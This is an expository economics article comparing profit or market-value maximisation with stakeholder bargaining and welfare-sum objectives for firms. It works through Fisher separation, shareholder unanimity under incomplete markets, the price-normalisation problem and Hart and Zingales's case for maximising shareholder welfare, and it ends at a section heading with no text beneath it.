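# Resource maximisation and stakeholder bargaining as objectives for firms and other agents

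## Two models of what a firm or agent is for

The objective of a firm, or of any agent that acts for other people, is the ranking it uses to choose among its possible plans. Economists describe that ranking in two main ways. In the resource-maximising model, the firm chooses the plan that yields the most of one quantity, such as profit, market value or wealth. In the bargaining model, the people whose cooperation the firm needs, including workers, customers, suppliers, lenders and owners, agree on the plan. The argument over whose interests a company should serve goes back at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the *Harvard Law Review*, as Zingales recounts in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*.

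Suppose a plant manager must decide whether to spend $1 million on overhauling old equipment. Skipping the overhaul raises this year's profit by that amount but adds a one-in-ten chance of a serious breakdown next year. The breakdown would cost the owners $6.3 million in repairs and lost output, injure workers and leave customers without supplies.

In everyday accounting, profit is a year's revenue less that year's costs, and by that measure the manager should skip the overhaul. Economists usually take a longer view. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) defines profit as the market value of future output minus the cost of present inputs. To compare the two, economists divide future money by one plus the interest rate once for each year of waiting, which gives its discounted present value. Skipping the overhaul adds a breakdown risk with an expected loss of $630,000 next year,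 which has a present value of $600,000 at 5 per cent interest. Market value is what the firm's shares would sell for, given the plan it has chosen. Investors who price a risk at its expected cost would value the shares $600,000 lower, but the owners would keep the $1 million not spent on the overhaul, so they would still be $400,000 better off.

The workers and customers are stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who contributes to a firm or is affected by it, including shareholders. Suppose the added risk, calculated the same way, costs the workers $500,000 and the customers $300,000. Total surplus is the sum of what all parties gain by dealing with the firm rather than not dealing with it. Skipping the overhaul lowers total surplus by $400,000, because the owners gain $400,000 while the workers and customers lose $800,000.

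### The case for a single objective

Even if only the owners' interests count, the owners may want different things. A retired shareholder may want income now, and a younger one may prefer to wait for a larger sum. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, gave the classic reason why they can still agree on a plan. His example is a landowner who can use his land as a mine, a farm or a forest. The mine would bring in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it ran out after ten. The farm would bring in $450 a year for ever. The forest would bring in nothing for two years and then a rising income that settles at $500. At 5 per cent interest the land is worth $9,110 as a mine, $9,000 as a farm and $8,820 as a forest.

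Fisher showed that the mine is better than the farm even for an owner who wants a steady income. That owner can lend out most of the early proceeds and live on the repayments and interest later, which gives $455.50 a year for ever, against $450 from the farm. An owner who would rather wait for income can also take the mine and lend, and ends up with $516 a year where the forest would have paid $500. The best use of the land therefore doesn't depend on the owner's tastes, which affect only how the owner spends the money over time. Economists call this Fisher separation. The best use does depend on the interest rate, since the farm is worth the most at 4½ per cent and the forest at 4 per cent.

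The argument assumes that the owner can borrow and lend freely at one rate. Fisher called that assumption "a violent one". Someone who owns only a young forest and cannot borrow against it may have to choose a less valuable plan in order to eat.

Fisher also assumed, at this stage of the book, that owners know the future. His reasoning carries over to an uncertain world if markets are complete, meaning that people can buy and sell today a claim to income in every circumstance that might arise. Let π be the list of today's prices for one unit of income in each circumstance, with present income priced at one. Let *y* be the firm's plan, with inputs counted as negative and outputs as positive. An owner with a share δ of the firm and other income ω can then afford any pattern of consumption *x* for which

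π·*x* = π·ω + δ(π·*y*).

The plan affects what the owner can afford only through the firm's profit, π·*y*. A more profitable plan lets every owner buy more of what they want, whether safety or a gamble, as long as the firm is too small for its choice to affect prices. With complete markets and perfect competition, a firm's owners therefore unanimously want it to maximise profit, a benchmark result that Hart (1979) takes as a starting point in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*. When markets are incomplete, some risks have no price, so π is no longer unique and "profit" may not be a single number.

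Agreement among owners does not by itself make a plan good for anyone else, and Zierhut and Hara carefully distinguish the two. A separate result, the first theorem of welfare economics, connects shareholders' interests to everyone else's. In *A Comparative Theory of Corporate Governance*, Allen and Gale (2002) state that if firms maximise their shareholders' wealth and individuals pursue their own interests, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. The theorem holds only under strong assumptions, including complete markets, perfect competition and equally good information on all sides. It does not address whether the distribution of income is fair, which economists who rely on it leave to taxes and transfers.

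The plant shows why the theorem works. In such markets, workers know about the added danger and can leave for equally good jobs, so they stay only for an extra $500,000 in pay. Customers know the supply will be less reliable and pay $300,000 less for it. Skipping the overhaul now loses the owners $400,000 instead of earning them $400,000, so a manager who cares only about profit orders the overhaul. The owners' gain now equals the change in total surplus, because the firm pays for the harm through higher wages and lower prices. Most of the disagreement between the two models concerns cases in which the firm does not pay for the harm in this way.

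The best-known defence of profit in public debate is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), published in the *New York Times Magazine*. It starts from the relation between an agent and a principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and hardly mentions efficiency. Friedman argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which "generally will be to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is therefore spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages drop. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds, a power that democracies give to elected legislatures and limit with checks.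 He added that skill in running a company gives an executive no special knowledge of how to fight inflation or poverty.

This argument still permits much of what looks like generosity. Friedman wrote that a large employer in a small town may do well to pay for local amenities, because they attract good staff and reduce theft and sabotage. He objected only to calling such spending a social responsibility. The word "generally" also matters, because Friedman allowed that owners may found a corporation for some other purpose, such as running a hospital, and the manager's duty is then to provide that service. His premises therefore support obeying the owners, and they support pursuing profit only where the owners want it. A shareholder who lives beside the plant may well want the overhaul.

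In 2001, the financial economist Michael Jensen added the logical argument that a manager cannot maximise in more than one direction at once. A plant manager told to maximise both profit and safety cannot decide whether to skip an overhaul, because skipping it is better for profit but worse for safety. The manager can follow the instruction only once someone sets how much profit a given amount of safety is worth. Jensen concluded that firms should pursue long-run market value.

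The logic is sound, but it supports less than that conclusion. It shows that a manager who is to maximise needs one ranking of plans. Profit provides one, and so does profit minus a dollar for every dollar of harm to workers. To favor market value in particular, Jensen needed a further claim about accountability, which Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015), in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation*, quote: a duty to all stakeholders lets managers spend the firm's resources on their own favourite causes. The economist Jean Tirole made a similar complaint, that a manager can defend almost any decision by pointing to some group it helps. Shareholders can check a share price every day. Nobody publishes a daily figure for the welfare of a firm's workers. (A separate defence of profit, that competition eliminates firms which pursue anything else, is a claim about survival and not about what a firm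 is for.)

### The firm as a bargain

In the bargaining model, the firm's plan is what its contributors can agree on, given what each could do without the others. Nobody ranks the plans on everyone's behalf. Workers could take other jobs, lenders could put their money elsewhere and owners could sell the plant. A party's disagreement point is what it would get if no agreement were reached, and no party willingly accepts less. The parties divide whatever they can produce together beyond those fallback payoffs, and a party with better alternatives or more bargaining power gets a larger share of it. Friedman's ideal market is close to this model. He held that its governing principle is unanimity, since all cooperation is voluntary and people who do not benefit need not take part.

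Suppose now that the plant's workers cannot easily find equally good jobs. If the manager is free to skip the overhaul, the workers could offer to give up $450,000 in pay in exchange for it. That is more than the $400,000 the owners would gain by skipping it and less than the $500,000 the danger would cost the workers, so both sides should accept. If the workers instead have a right to refuse unsafe work, the owners would have to pay them at least $500,000 to work without the overhaul. That is more than the owners would gain, so the overhaul goes ahead and the workers give up nothing. The overhaul happens in both cases, but who pays for it depends on the parties' rights and alternatives.

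The need for agreement can also change the plan itself. Allen and Gale illustrate this with two managers who run a firm together, one in the first year of a two-year term and one in the last. Suppose the two split $6 a year equally if they serve the shareholders, or $10 once if they plunder the firm, after which the shareholders dismiss them. A manager in sole charge would plunder in the final year, when there is no job left to lose. With two managers, both must agree to a change of course. The one in the last year would take $5 instead of $3. The one in the first year refuses, because $3 in each of two years is more than $5 now and nothing next year. Allen and Gale suggest that the same reasoning applies to employees whose cooperation the firm needs.

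That protection depends on what the managers can offer each other. If the older manager could pay the younger one $1.50, both would gain by plundering, and the shareholders, who have no say in the deal, would bear the loss.

### The welfare sum, a third model

Writers on stakeholders often confuse stakeholder bargaining with maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Magill and colleagues give a precise version of the latter, in which the firm chooses the plan with the highest total of profit, consumers' surplus (what the product is worth to buyers, less what they pay) and workers' surplus (wages, less the burden of their effort), all weighted equally. This firm still meets Jensen's demand for a single ranking, because it maximises one quantity, though that quantity is no longer profit alone.

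When a firm maximises a weighted sum of benefits to different parties, somebody has to choose weights that don't depend on any party's ability to walk away. A high enough total can therefore justify a plan that leaves one group worse off than if it had never dealt with the firm. Bargaining rules out such a plan because the group would leave. But bargaining offers little to people who have nothing to withhold, and they can do much better under a weighted sum.

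*The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a company that has made its products in a small Midwestern town for over 30 years and now plans to move production abroad. It sells nothing in the United States, so it has little reason to fear a backlash from customers. A profit maximiser would give the workers and the town only what the law requires. Under stakeholder theory, as the article presents it, managers owe duties to every group and should help to retrain the workers and attract new industry, even at the shareholders' expense. A firm that maximised the welfare sum would pay for retraining whenever it was worth more to the workers than it cost the owners. In the stakeholder bargaining model, the outcome is close to the profit maximiser's, because the workers have almost nothing to bargain with once the company no longer needs them.

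### What executives have said

Managers' support for the shareholder or stakeholder view of the firm differs by country. The standard evidence is Masaru Yoshimori's survey of executives in five countries, published as *Whose company is it?* (1995). Respondents chose whether a company exists for the interest of all stakeholders or should put shareholder interest first. Magill and colleagues report that 97 per cent of chief executives in Japan and 84 per cent in Germany chose stakeholders, while 76 per cent in the United States and 70 per cent in the United Kingdom chose shareholders. Allen and Gale give figures within a point of these, describe the respondents as senior managers, and add France, where 78 per cent chose stakeholders. The countries divided the same way when respondents were asked whether a company under pressure should protect its dividend or its employees' jobs.

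Yoshimori collected these answers in 1991, so they are old, although *What is a Business Corporation?* (Iwai, 2025) adds that recent studies still find a large gap between British and American companies on one side and Japanese and continental European ones on the other. The answers also record which of two sentences executives chose, which may differ from what their companies did. A manager who chose "all stakeholders" could think of the firm as a bargain or could want to maximise everyone's welfare. The survey does establish that maximising for shareholders was not the accepted purpose of the firm everywhere that large companies prospered.

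The choice between the models therefore depends on how each performs when markets are incomplete or uncompetitive. The three most important questions are whether the quantity to be maximised is well defined when some risks have no price, whether bargaining can replace maximisation given that some of the people affected have little to bargain with, and whether a firm can keep following the policy without running out of money or of people willing to deal with it.

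## When profit is not a single quantity

The case for profit as a single objective depends on the assumptions that markets are complete and that the firm is too small to affect prices. If a firm has market power, its choices change the prices used to measure its profit. Part of a firm's output has no market price if it depends on risks that nobody trades. In either case, two managers can both try to maximise profit and choose different plans.

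### Market power and the choice of units

Suppose an economy has two goods, grain and cloth, and a single firm makes cloth at a cost of 2 bushels of grain per metre. If the firm charges *P* bushels per metre, it sells 10 − *P* metres. Its profit in grain is

(*P* − 2)(10 − *P*),

which peaks at *P* = 6. The firm then sells 4 metres and earns 16 bushels. Grain is the numéraire here, the good in whose units the manager measures prices and profits.

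The manager could just as well measure in cloth. A metre of cloth costs *P* bushels, so the profit in cloth is

(*P* − 2)(10 − *P*)/*P* = 12 − *P* − 20/*P*.

This peaks at *P* = √20, or about 4.47. The firm earns only 13.7 bushels at that price, but they buy 3.06 metres of cloth. The 16 bushels it could earn by charging 6 would buy only 2.67 metres.

The choice of unit matters because the firm's plans differ in *P*, so dividing each plan's profit by *P* can change their ranking. If the firm had no influence over the price, every profit would be divided by the same number and the ranking would stay the same, as it does when dollars are converted into euros. Measuring profit in money does not solve the problem, because its value to the owners depends on the prices of the things they buy, and the firm sets one of those prices.

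The economists Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-Philippe Vial raised this problem in 1972, using a model of an economy with a few large firms. In *The price normalization problem in imperfect competition* (1999), Dierker and Grodal pointed out that changing the unit changes the firm's objective and, when several large firms compete, can also change the outcome at which no firm gains by altering its own plan. They concluded that a firm's objective should not depend on a choice of unit that has no economic meaning.

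The choice is meaningful for owners who also buy the product. Owners who use no cloth care only about how much grain they earn, so they want a price of 6. Owners who have no other wealth and spend all their profits on cloth want a price of 4.47. *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1977) gives a more extreme case. A country's only carmaker must, for technical reasons, paint all its cars the same colour, either blue or pink. Most buyers prefer blue, so blue cars maximise the firm's value. A shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink despite a considerable loss on the shares.

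### Maximising the owners' real wealth

Dierker and Grodal proposed an objective that takes the owners' own purchases into account. A price maximises the shareholders' *real wealth* if no other price would let them, as a group, afford everything they now buy and have something left over. Let *D*₀(*P*) and *D*₁(*P*) be the grain and cloth that the owners buy in total when the firm charges *P*, and let *W*(*P*) be their total wealth, including profit. The price *P\** maximises real wealth if there is no price *P* for which

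*D*₀(*P\**) + *P* · *D*₁(*P\**) < *W*(*P*).

This test uses only relative prices, so it gives the same answer whether prices are measured in grain or cloth. It also requires much less information than working out what would make each owner happiest, because the firm needs to know what its owners buy in total but not their preferences.

Raising the price by one bushel makes the owners pay one more bushel for each metre they buy. They should therefore keep raising it until the extra profit from a small increase equals the extra amount they pay for their own cloth. In *Objectives of an Imperfectly Competitive Firm*, Dierker, Dierker and Grodal (2000) write this condition as Π′(*P*) = *D*₁(*P*), where Π is profit and *D*₁(*P*) is the number of metres the owners buy at price *P*. In the cloth example, Π′(*P*) is 12 − 2*P*, so if the owners always buy 2 metres, the best price is 5. Charging 6 instead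 would raise profit from 15 bushels to 16, but the owners would pay 2 more bushels for their own cloth.

| What the owners buy | Price that maximises their real wealth | Profit in grain |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 6 | 16 |
| 2 metres at any price | 5 | 15 |
| As much cloth as their profits will buy, and nothing else | 4.47 | 13.7 |
| All the cloth the firm makes | 2 | 0 |

When the owners are the only customers, the rule leads them to sell the cloth at cost. A consumers' cooperative is close to this case. Shareholders who buy very little of what their company makes lose almost nothing by counting profit in money. If they buy a tenth of a metre, for example, the best price is 5.95. The choice of units therefore matters little in practice for most listed companies, but it is a serious problem for theories that treat profit as the natural goal of every firm.

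Real wealth is a test for the owners as a group, but individual owners can still disagree. Suppose two people each own half the cloth firm, and only one of them buys cloth, always 2 metres. The buyer does best at a price of 4 and the other owner at 6. Maximising their joint real wealth gives a price of 5, which neither would have chosen.

There may also be no price that maximises real wealth, because comparisons between prices can run in a circle, with each price beating the next and the last beating the first. Dierker and Grodal proved that a maximum exists under certain conditions. One condition is that the profit function is concave, meaning each further price increase adds less to profit than the one before.

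Real wealth may also have several maxima. Dierker and colleagues constructed an example in which a firm has a unit cost of 1 and two owners, one holding 99.9 per cent of the shares. Real wealth peaks at a price of about 12.94 and again at about 500.48. The goods that the owners buy at either price could be divided differently between them so that both would be better off than at the other price, so each price looks wasteful compared with the other. This happens because the division of shares and other wealth between the owners is fixed. The owners' surplus is their total wealth at a given price, less what they would need to be as well off as at the price under test. If this surplus is concave in the price, the problem cannot arise.

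Finally, the rule gives no weight to customers who own no shares. When its owners buy 2 metres, the firm charges everyone else 5 bushels for cloth that costs 2 bushels to make.

### Risks without a price

Market power can make the choice of units matter even when one person owns the whole firm. Ventura (2004) observes in *Investment Decisions and Normalization with Incomplete Markets* that missing markets cause a problem only when several people own the firm. A sole owner can fill in the missing prices with their own valuation of each kind of future income, but several owners may value that income differently.

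Suppose Anna and Ben own a company whose income next year depends on whether the year is dry or wet. A safe plan, (1, 1), pays 1 in either case. A risky plan, (2, 0), pays 2 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Both plans cost the same today and are small compared with the owners' other income. Anna's other income falls in dry years, so she would give up 0.6 units of income today for one unit in a dry year, but only 0.3 for one in a wet year. Ben's other income falls in wet years, so his valuations are the reverse.

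| | One unit if dry | One unit if wet | Safe plan (1, 1) | Risky plan (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

They agree that the safe plan is worth 0.9. This agreement is expected if investors trade a bond that pays 1 whatever the weather. Anyone who valued the bond above its market price would buy more, and anyone who valued it below would sell, until everyone valued it at the market price. Trading doesn't align their valuations of dry-year income in this way, because nobody sells a claim to income in dry years alone.

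The bond's price of 0.9 fixes only the sum of the two missing prices. Dry-year income could have any price between 0 and 0.9, so the risky plan could be worth anything from 0 to 1.8. Zierhut and Hara's general rule is that market prices determine the value of any plan whose payoffs investors could reproduce by combining traded assets. For other plans, the number of prices left open equals the number of possible future circumstances minus the number of independent assets. Here there are two kinds of weather and one bond, so one price is open.

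The firm cannot look up how investors would value the risky plan, because a price would appear only after the firm chose the plan. Its shares would then become a claim to dry-year income, and trading in them would reveal the price.

Some plans can be compared without the missing price. A plan that pays (2, 1) is better than the safe plan for Anna, Ben and anyone else who prefers more income to less. Maximising profit therefore still rules out waste, but it can't rank two plans when one pays more in some circumstances and less in others, as is usual when a firm decides how much risk to take.

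### Averaging the owners' valuations

The two best-known proposals for such cases weight each owner's valuations by their share of the firm. Jacques Drèze proposed in 1974 that the firm should use final shareholdings, those held after trading. Grossman and Hart (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, used initial shareholdings, those held before trading.

Using initial rather than final shares as weights can change which plan is selected. Suppose Anna starts with 75 per cent of the company and sells shares to Ben until she has 25 per cent. With the initial shares as weights, a unit of dry-year income is worth 0.525 and the risky plan is worth 1.05, so the Grossman–Hart criterion selects the risky plan. With the final shares, the risky plan is worth only 0.75, so the Drèze criterion selects the safe plan.

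Drèze's average rests on a test of whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers. When Anna holds 25 per cent, she gains 0.075 (a quarter of 0.3) from moving to the risky plan and Ben loses 0.225, so she cannot pay him enough to accept it. If the firm follows the Drèze criterion, no other use of the same investment, even with payments among the final owners, would make them all better off. Zierhut and Hara call this a weak form of support for profit maximisation, because the "profit" is a weighted sum of private opinions.

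The Grossman–Hart criterion needs a further assumption, because owners judge the plan before they trade and so must predict how it would change the share price. The criterion assumes that each owner bases this prediction on his or her own valuations. Anna would expect shares in the risky plan to sell for 1.2 and Ben would expect 0.6, so at least one of them must be wrong. Zierhut and Hara cite an example by Egbert and Hildegard Dierker in which such mistakes leave all the original owners worse off than if the firm departed from the criterion and they made suitable payments to one another.

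Ventura found that both criteria also depend on the unit in which the owners express their valuations. Suppose Anna and Ben each own half of the company. In units of today's income, the risky and safe plans tie at an average of 0.9, because choosing the risky plan over the safe one gains Anna 0.3 and loses Ben 0.3. Anna values a unit of dry-year income at 0.6, so her gain equals half a unit of it. Ben values a unit at 0.3, so his loss equals a whole unit. In dry-year income, his loss is therefore larger than her gain, and the safe plan wins. In wet-year income, her gain is larger, and the risky plan wins.

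Ventura's own example concerns time instead of weather. A firm with two equal owners can invest *k* units now and half as much in the next period to produce 2√*k* in the period after that. If the owners express their valuations in present income, the best *k* is 64/49, or about 1.31. With the same owners, technology and shares, it is 1.96 in second-period income and 0.64 in third-period income. Ventura therefore warned that when companies discount future cash flows at an average of their shareholders' discount rates, the choice of date affects which investments they approve.

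There is a good argument for using present income as the unit. A test based on compensation should use the form in which people could pay it, and Zierhut and Hara assume that owners compensate one another at the start, when nobody has to rely on a promise. In practice, companies do not collect money from shareholders who like a plan and pass it to those who don't. Without those payments, the choice of unit implicitly gives some shareholders more weight than others. Dry-year income favours Ben, and wet-year income favours Anna.

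Economists call a plan *constrained efficient* if a planner who could redistribute shares and present income, but could not create the missing markets, would be unable to make everyone better off. Zierhut proved in 2017 that when markets are incomplete, a majority of shareholders would vote such a plan down for all but vanishingly rare combinations of people's incomes. An efficient plan must be the best one by a share-weighted average of shareholders' valuations, but a plan can survive every majority vote only if it is the best one by some single shareholder's valuations. The average almost never matches any one shareholder's valuations, so majority voting does not support the averaging rules.

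### When owners agree

The most important reply to all this is that shareholders can sell. Ben dislikes holding the risky plan, but if other investors would pay a high price for it, he may be happy for the firm to choose it and then sell out. Grossman and Stiglitz made this reasoning exact. Let an owner begin with a share *a* of the firm and keep a share *b* after trading. Suppose a small change in the plan requires extra investment *k*, raises the market value of the whole firm by *m*, and adds output that this owner personally values at *v*. The owner's gain is

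(*a* − *b*)*m* + *bv* − *ak*.

A founder who sells everything has *b* = 0 and gains *a*(*m* − *k*). Every such founder wants the highest market value net of investment, regardless of their view of the risk. An owner who never trades has *a* = *b* and gains *a*(*v* − *k*), which depends on the owner's personal valuation but not on the share price. Most shareholders in a listed company fall between these cases, and they can disagree because they trade different amounts.

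Hart argued in 1979 that the disagreement over goals disappears when each firm is negligible relative to the economy. In his model, the number of active firms grows with the population, and any one firm's effect on prices shrinks towards zero. All the original shareholders then want their firm to maximise its net market value, even if some risks have no price. As with complete markets, this is because a higher value makes every owner richer without changing other prices.

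Hart acknowledged a limit to this result. Shareholders may agree to maximise market value and still disagree about which plan would do so, because they must guess any price that the market does not quote. Anna and Ben would be in this position. Zierhut and Hara are more critical, pointing out that the result depends on each plan leading to only one possible set of market prices, which holds for a few special kinds of preferences. They read the result as a proof that owners reject wasteful plans, which still allows owners to prefer different efficient ones.

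Their 2025 survey sorts fifty years of such results by whether the owners judge the plan before or after trading, and by whether they can compensate one another. Together these give four tests of unanimity.

| Test | Who could object to the plan | When a profit-maximising plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| Group, after trading | Final shareholders who can compensate one another | Traded assets, including the firm's own shares, can reproduce every output the firm could choose |
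| Individual, after trading | Any one final shareholder | Traded assets, including the firm's own shares, can reproduce every output the firm could choose |
| Group, before trading | Original shareholders who can compensate one another | Other assets alone can reproduce every output, and everyone in the economy is an original shareholder |
| Individual, before trading | Any one original shareholder | Other assets alone can reproduce every output, and the firm's plan does not affect prices |

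Economists say that *spanning* holds when investors can reproduce the firm's possible outputs with traded assets. It would hold for Anna and Ben if investors could also trade a claim to dry-year income. If that claim traded at 0.5, wet-year income would be worth 0.4, since the bond still costs 0.9. Anna would buy dry-year claims and Ben would sell them until both valued dry-year income at 0.5. The risky plan would then be worth 1.0 to each of them, and both would choose it. Spanning is a weaker condition than complete markets, because investors need to price only the risks that this firm could take.

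Profit maximisation at given prices satisfies a firm's owners as a group only if everyone is an original shareholder, because the firm's plan can still change the prices of other assets before trading begins. If some people own none of the firm, its owners can gain by moving those prices against them, and they will prefer that to a plan that takes prices as given.

Spanning can also follow from the firm's technology. If a farm can only plant more or fewer acres of the same crop, its harvests in good and bad years always keep the same proportions. Its own shares are then enough to price any change in scale, and its final owners agree. If investors care only about the average and variance of their income, can save and borrow at a safe rate, and can trade away the risks in their other income, they share risk as well as they would in complete markets. A profit-maximising plan then passes three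 of the four tests if everyone holds some of the firm's shares at the start. In Zierhut and Hara's example, it fails the strictest test, individual approval before trading, unless output carries no risk or each owner's initial share matches his or her part of the economy's total tolerance for risk.

That failure has the same source as the problem of the cloth firm. Zierhut and Hara argue that a change of plan can alter the prices at which owners spend their profits even when markets are complete, a case in which economists in the 1970s often took owners' agreement on profit for granted. Grossman and Stiglitz give an example in which a firm is the only supplier of a particular risk and its shareholders are its customers for that risk, so they all want the firm to grow beyond the size that maximises its value.

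*A Consistent Firm Objective When Markets are Incomplete* defends profit more broadly. Its main result is that every coalition of a firm's current shareholders approves a profit-maximising plan in every period, whatever has happened. This approval comes after the fact, so the result does not settle disputes among the original owners before they trade. Zierhut and Hara also question a common argument for profit at that stage. Once the market has closed, an owner receives a share of the firm's output and can no longer sell it, so it is unclear why the output's market value should matter.

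Grossman and Stiglitz's main evidence from real companies was the closed-end fund, a company that does nothing but hold other companies' shares. Such funds usually traded for much less than their holdings were worth. Managers could have raised a fund's value immediately by selling the holdings and handing out the cash. Since they did not, Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that shareholders did not want value maximised. The inference is weak because managers who earn fees from a fund have their own reasons to keep it open, and the same article explains why outsiders find it hard to take over a firm and change its policy. The discounts show that some firms did not maximise their value, but not that their shareholders were content with that.

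### Whose valuation to use

"Maximise profit" is a definite objective when every risk the firm might take has a market price and the firm's choice does not affect the prices its owners face. It is also nearly definite when owners buy little of what the firm sells and plan to sell their shares soon, provided they can estimate what investors will pay for them.

When a plant manager is deciding whether to skip a $1 million overhaul, the owners' agreement can depend on whether they can insure against a breakdown. If an insurer will cover their breakdown losses for a premium of $650,000, skipping the overhaul is worth $350,000 to all the owners, however cautious they are. If nobody will insure the plant, telling the manager to maximise profit does not settle the decision, because the owners may value the risk differently. A shareholder whose small stake is one of many investments may put the cost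 of the risk at its expected value of $600,000 and want to skip the overhaul, while a founder with most of her savings in the company may put it at more than $1 million and want the overhaul done.

Someone must then decide whose valuation counts. A sole owner can use her own, but the directors of a widely held company have to weight their shareholders' valuations by initial shares, by final shares or by the preferences of whoever controls the most votes. Each choice favours some owners over others. Jensen's objection to pursuing several goals at once therefore applies even to a manager who serves only shareholders when important risks have no price.

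## Putting other people's gains and losses into the objective

The disputes between owners so far concern their own money, risks and purchases. Many owners also care about harm to other people, and some economists argue that a firm should count such harm even if its owners don't. One proposal is to maximise shareholder welfare, which gives harm to others as much weight as the shareholders do. Another is to maximise total surplus, the welfare sum described earlier.

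### When dividends cannot undo the damage

Shareholders are ordinary people, and some pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, ask why someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want a company they own to do the same. They agree with Friedman that managers should follow the owners' wishes, but they deny that owners always want to maximise market value.

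Friedman argued that a company should make money and let its owners do good with their dividends. This works for charity, because owners could give away the same $1,000 that the company would have given, and they may prefer different causes. The argument depends on profit and harm being separable, meaning that owners can undo any harm the firm does for no more than it would have cost the firm to avoid it.

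Suppose a firm can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage to outsiders, or earn $100 and cause none. The dirty plan earns the owners an extra $50. If repairing the damage costs $50 or less, they can use that money to repair it. If repair costs $200 or is impossible, choosing the clean plan is the only sensible way to prevent the damage.

Hart and Zingales's main example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines, which have been used in mass shootings. Shareholders who object could donate their dividends to gun-control campaigns, but that may achieve less per dollar than not selling the magazines. Trinity Church, a shareholder, sought a vote on a proposal to make the board oversee sales of especially dangerous products. Walmart went to court and won the right to leave the proposal off the ballot.

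Friedman also held that governments should deal with such harms. Hart and Zingales reply that politics often works badly and that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. They add that US Supreme Court rulings on gun ownership limit legislators' power to restrict magazines.

### Takeovers and votes

In Hart and Zingales's model, each owner gives harm to others a weight λ between 0 and 1. An owner who feels responsible for the decision prefers the clean plan if the profit it gives up is less than λ times the damage it avoids. In the example, 50 must be less than 60λ, so λ must exceed 5/6. The model also assumes that people feel responsible only for outcomes their own actions cause, so they are happy to hold shares in a polluting company if somebody else chose the pollution.

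This makes a clean company vulnerable to takeover. Suppose most shareholders would vote for the clean plan, so the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a company valuation of $120. Once in control, the bidder will switch to the dirty plan and force the remaining shareholders to sell at a valuation of $110. A small shareholder's choice is very unlikely to decide whether the bid succeeds, and selling is better either way. If the bid succeeds, selling early brings the higher price. If it fails, the shareholder can buy back in at the old price and keep the difference. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid. The bidder gains $30 and outsiders suffer $60 of damage.

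Nobody has a matching reason to take over a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a company worth $100 once clean. Even a buyer who already held a tenth of the shares, and felt guilty about a tenth of the damage, would weigh at most $6 of guilt against a $50 loss. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency of listed companies to ignore harm "amoral drift".

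The drift would be weaker if shareholders asked themselves what would happen if everyone sold. Those with a λ above 1/3 would then refuse the bid, because the $60 of damage multiplied by λ would exceed the $20 premium. American law has also made such bids difficult. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large companies, have limited bidders' ability to pay the remaining shareholders much less. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive and in effect forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift may persist because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise market value.

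As a remedy, Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. A vote affects the outcome only when it is decisive, so they assume that people vote as if theirs will be. In that case λ counts in full. Voting also has no built-in bias towards either plan, since a majority that cares mainly about money will choose the dirty one. To discourage frivolous proposals, they suggest requiring each one to have the support of perhaps 5 per cent of the shares. Investors who don't want to study each question could buy an index fund that promises to vote against, for example, sales of assault weapons.

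American rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder proposal to desegregate its buses. Shareholders have since become much more active on social and environmental issues. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by the same two economists, points out that shareholders sometimes push for actions that may lower market value, which is hard to explain if they want only money.

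How much harm voting would prevent depends on how owners understand their responsibility. In the 2017 model, someone who owns a thousandth of the firm weighs 5 cents of lost profit against 6 cents of damage. Hart and Zingales scaled the damage to the shareholding so that it would not far outweigh lost profit for small owners. A formula from a lecture by Hart (2021) instead applies λ to the decision's whole effect on other people. The clean plan costs this owner 5 cents and the other owners $49.95, but saves outsiders $60. Other people gain $10.05 overall, so a λ of about half of one per cent is enough for the owner to vote for the plan.

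This helps to explain why Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, reached a much more optimistic result. They found that voting achieves the socially optimal outcome if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares or boycotting products does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. One problem with selling is that less scrupulous investors buy the shares, so the company ends up owned by the people who care least. If most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting, but neither generally achieves the best outcome.

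Voting also needs a consistent majority. If shareholders differ only in how heavily they weigh one kind of harm, the median shareholder's preferred plan will beat every other. If plans differ in several ways, such as pollution, product safety and pay, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Hart and Zingales concede that market value could be the best workable objective if shareholders' social views differ enough, but they want evidence before accepting this.

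Competition can make owners more willing to avoid harm, because it leaves them less profit to give up. Suppose the firm makes 10 units, which cost $5 each with the dirty technology and $10 with the clean one. At a price of $20, it earns $150 or $100, as in the earlier example. If rivals drive the price down to $7, the dirty plan earns only $20 and the clean one would lose money, so the alternative to polluting is to close. Owners with a λ above 1/3 would vote to close, whereas at $20 they needed a λ above 5/6 to vote for the clean plan. But closing may not prevent the damage if a dirty rival takes over the customers. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

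### Why profit pays for too little prevention

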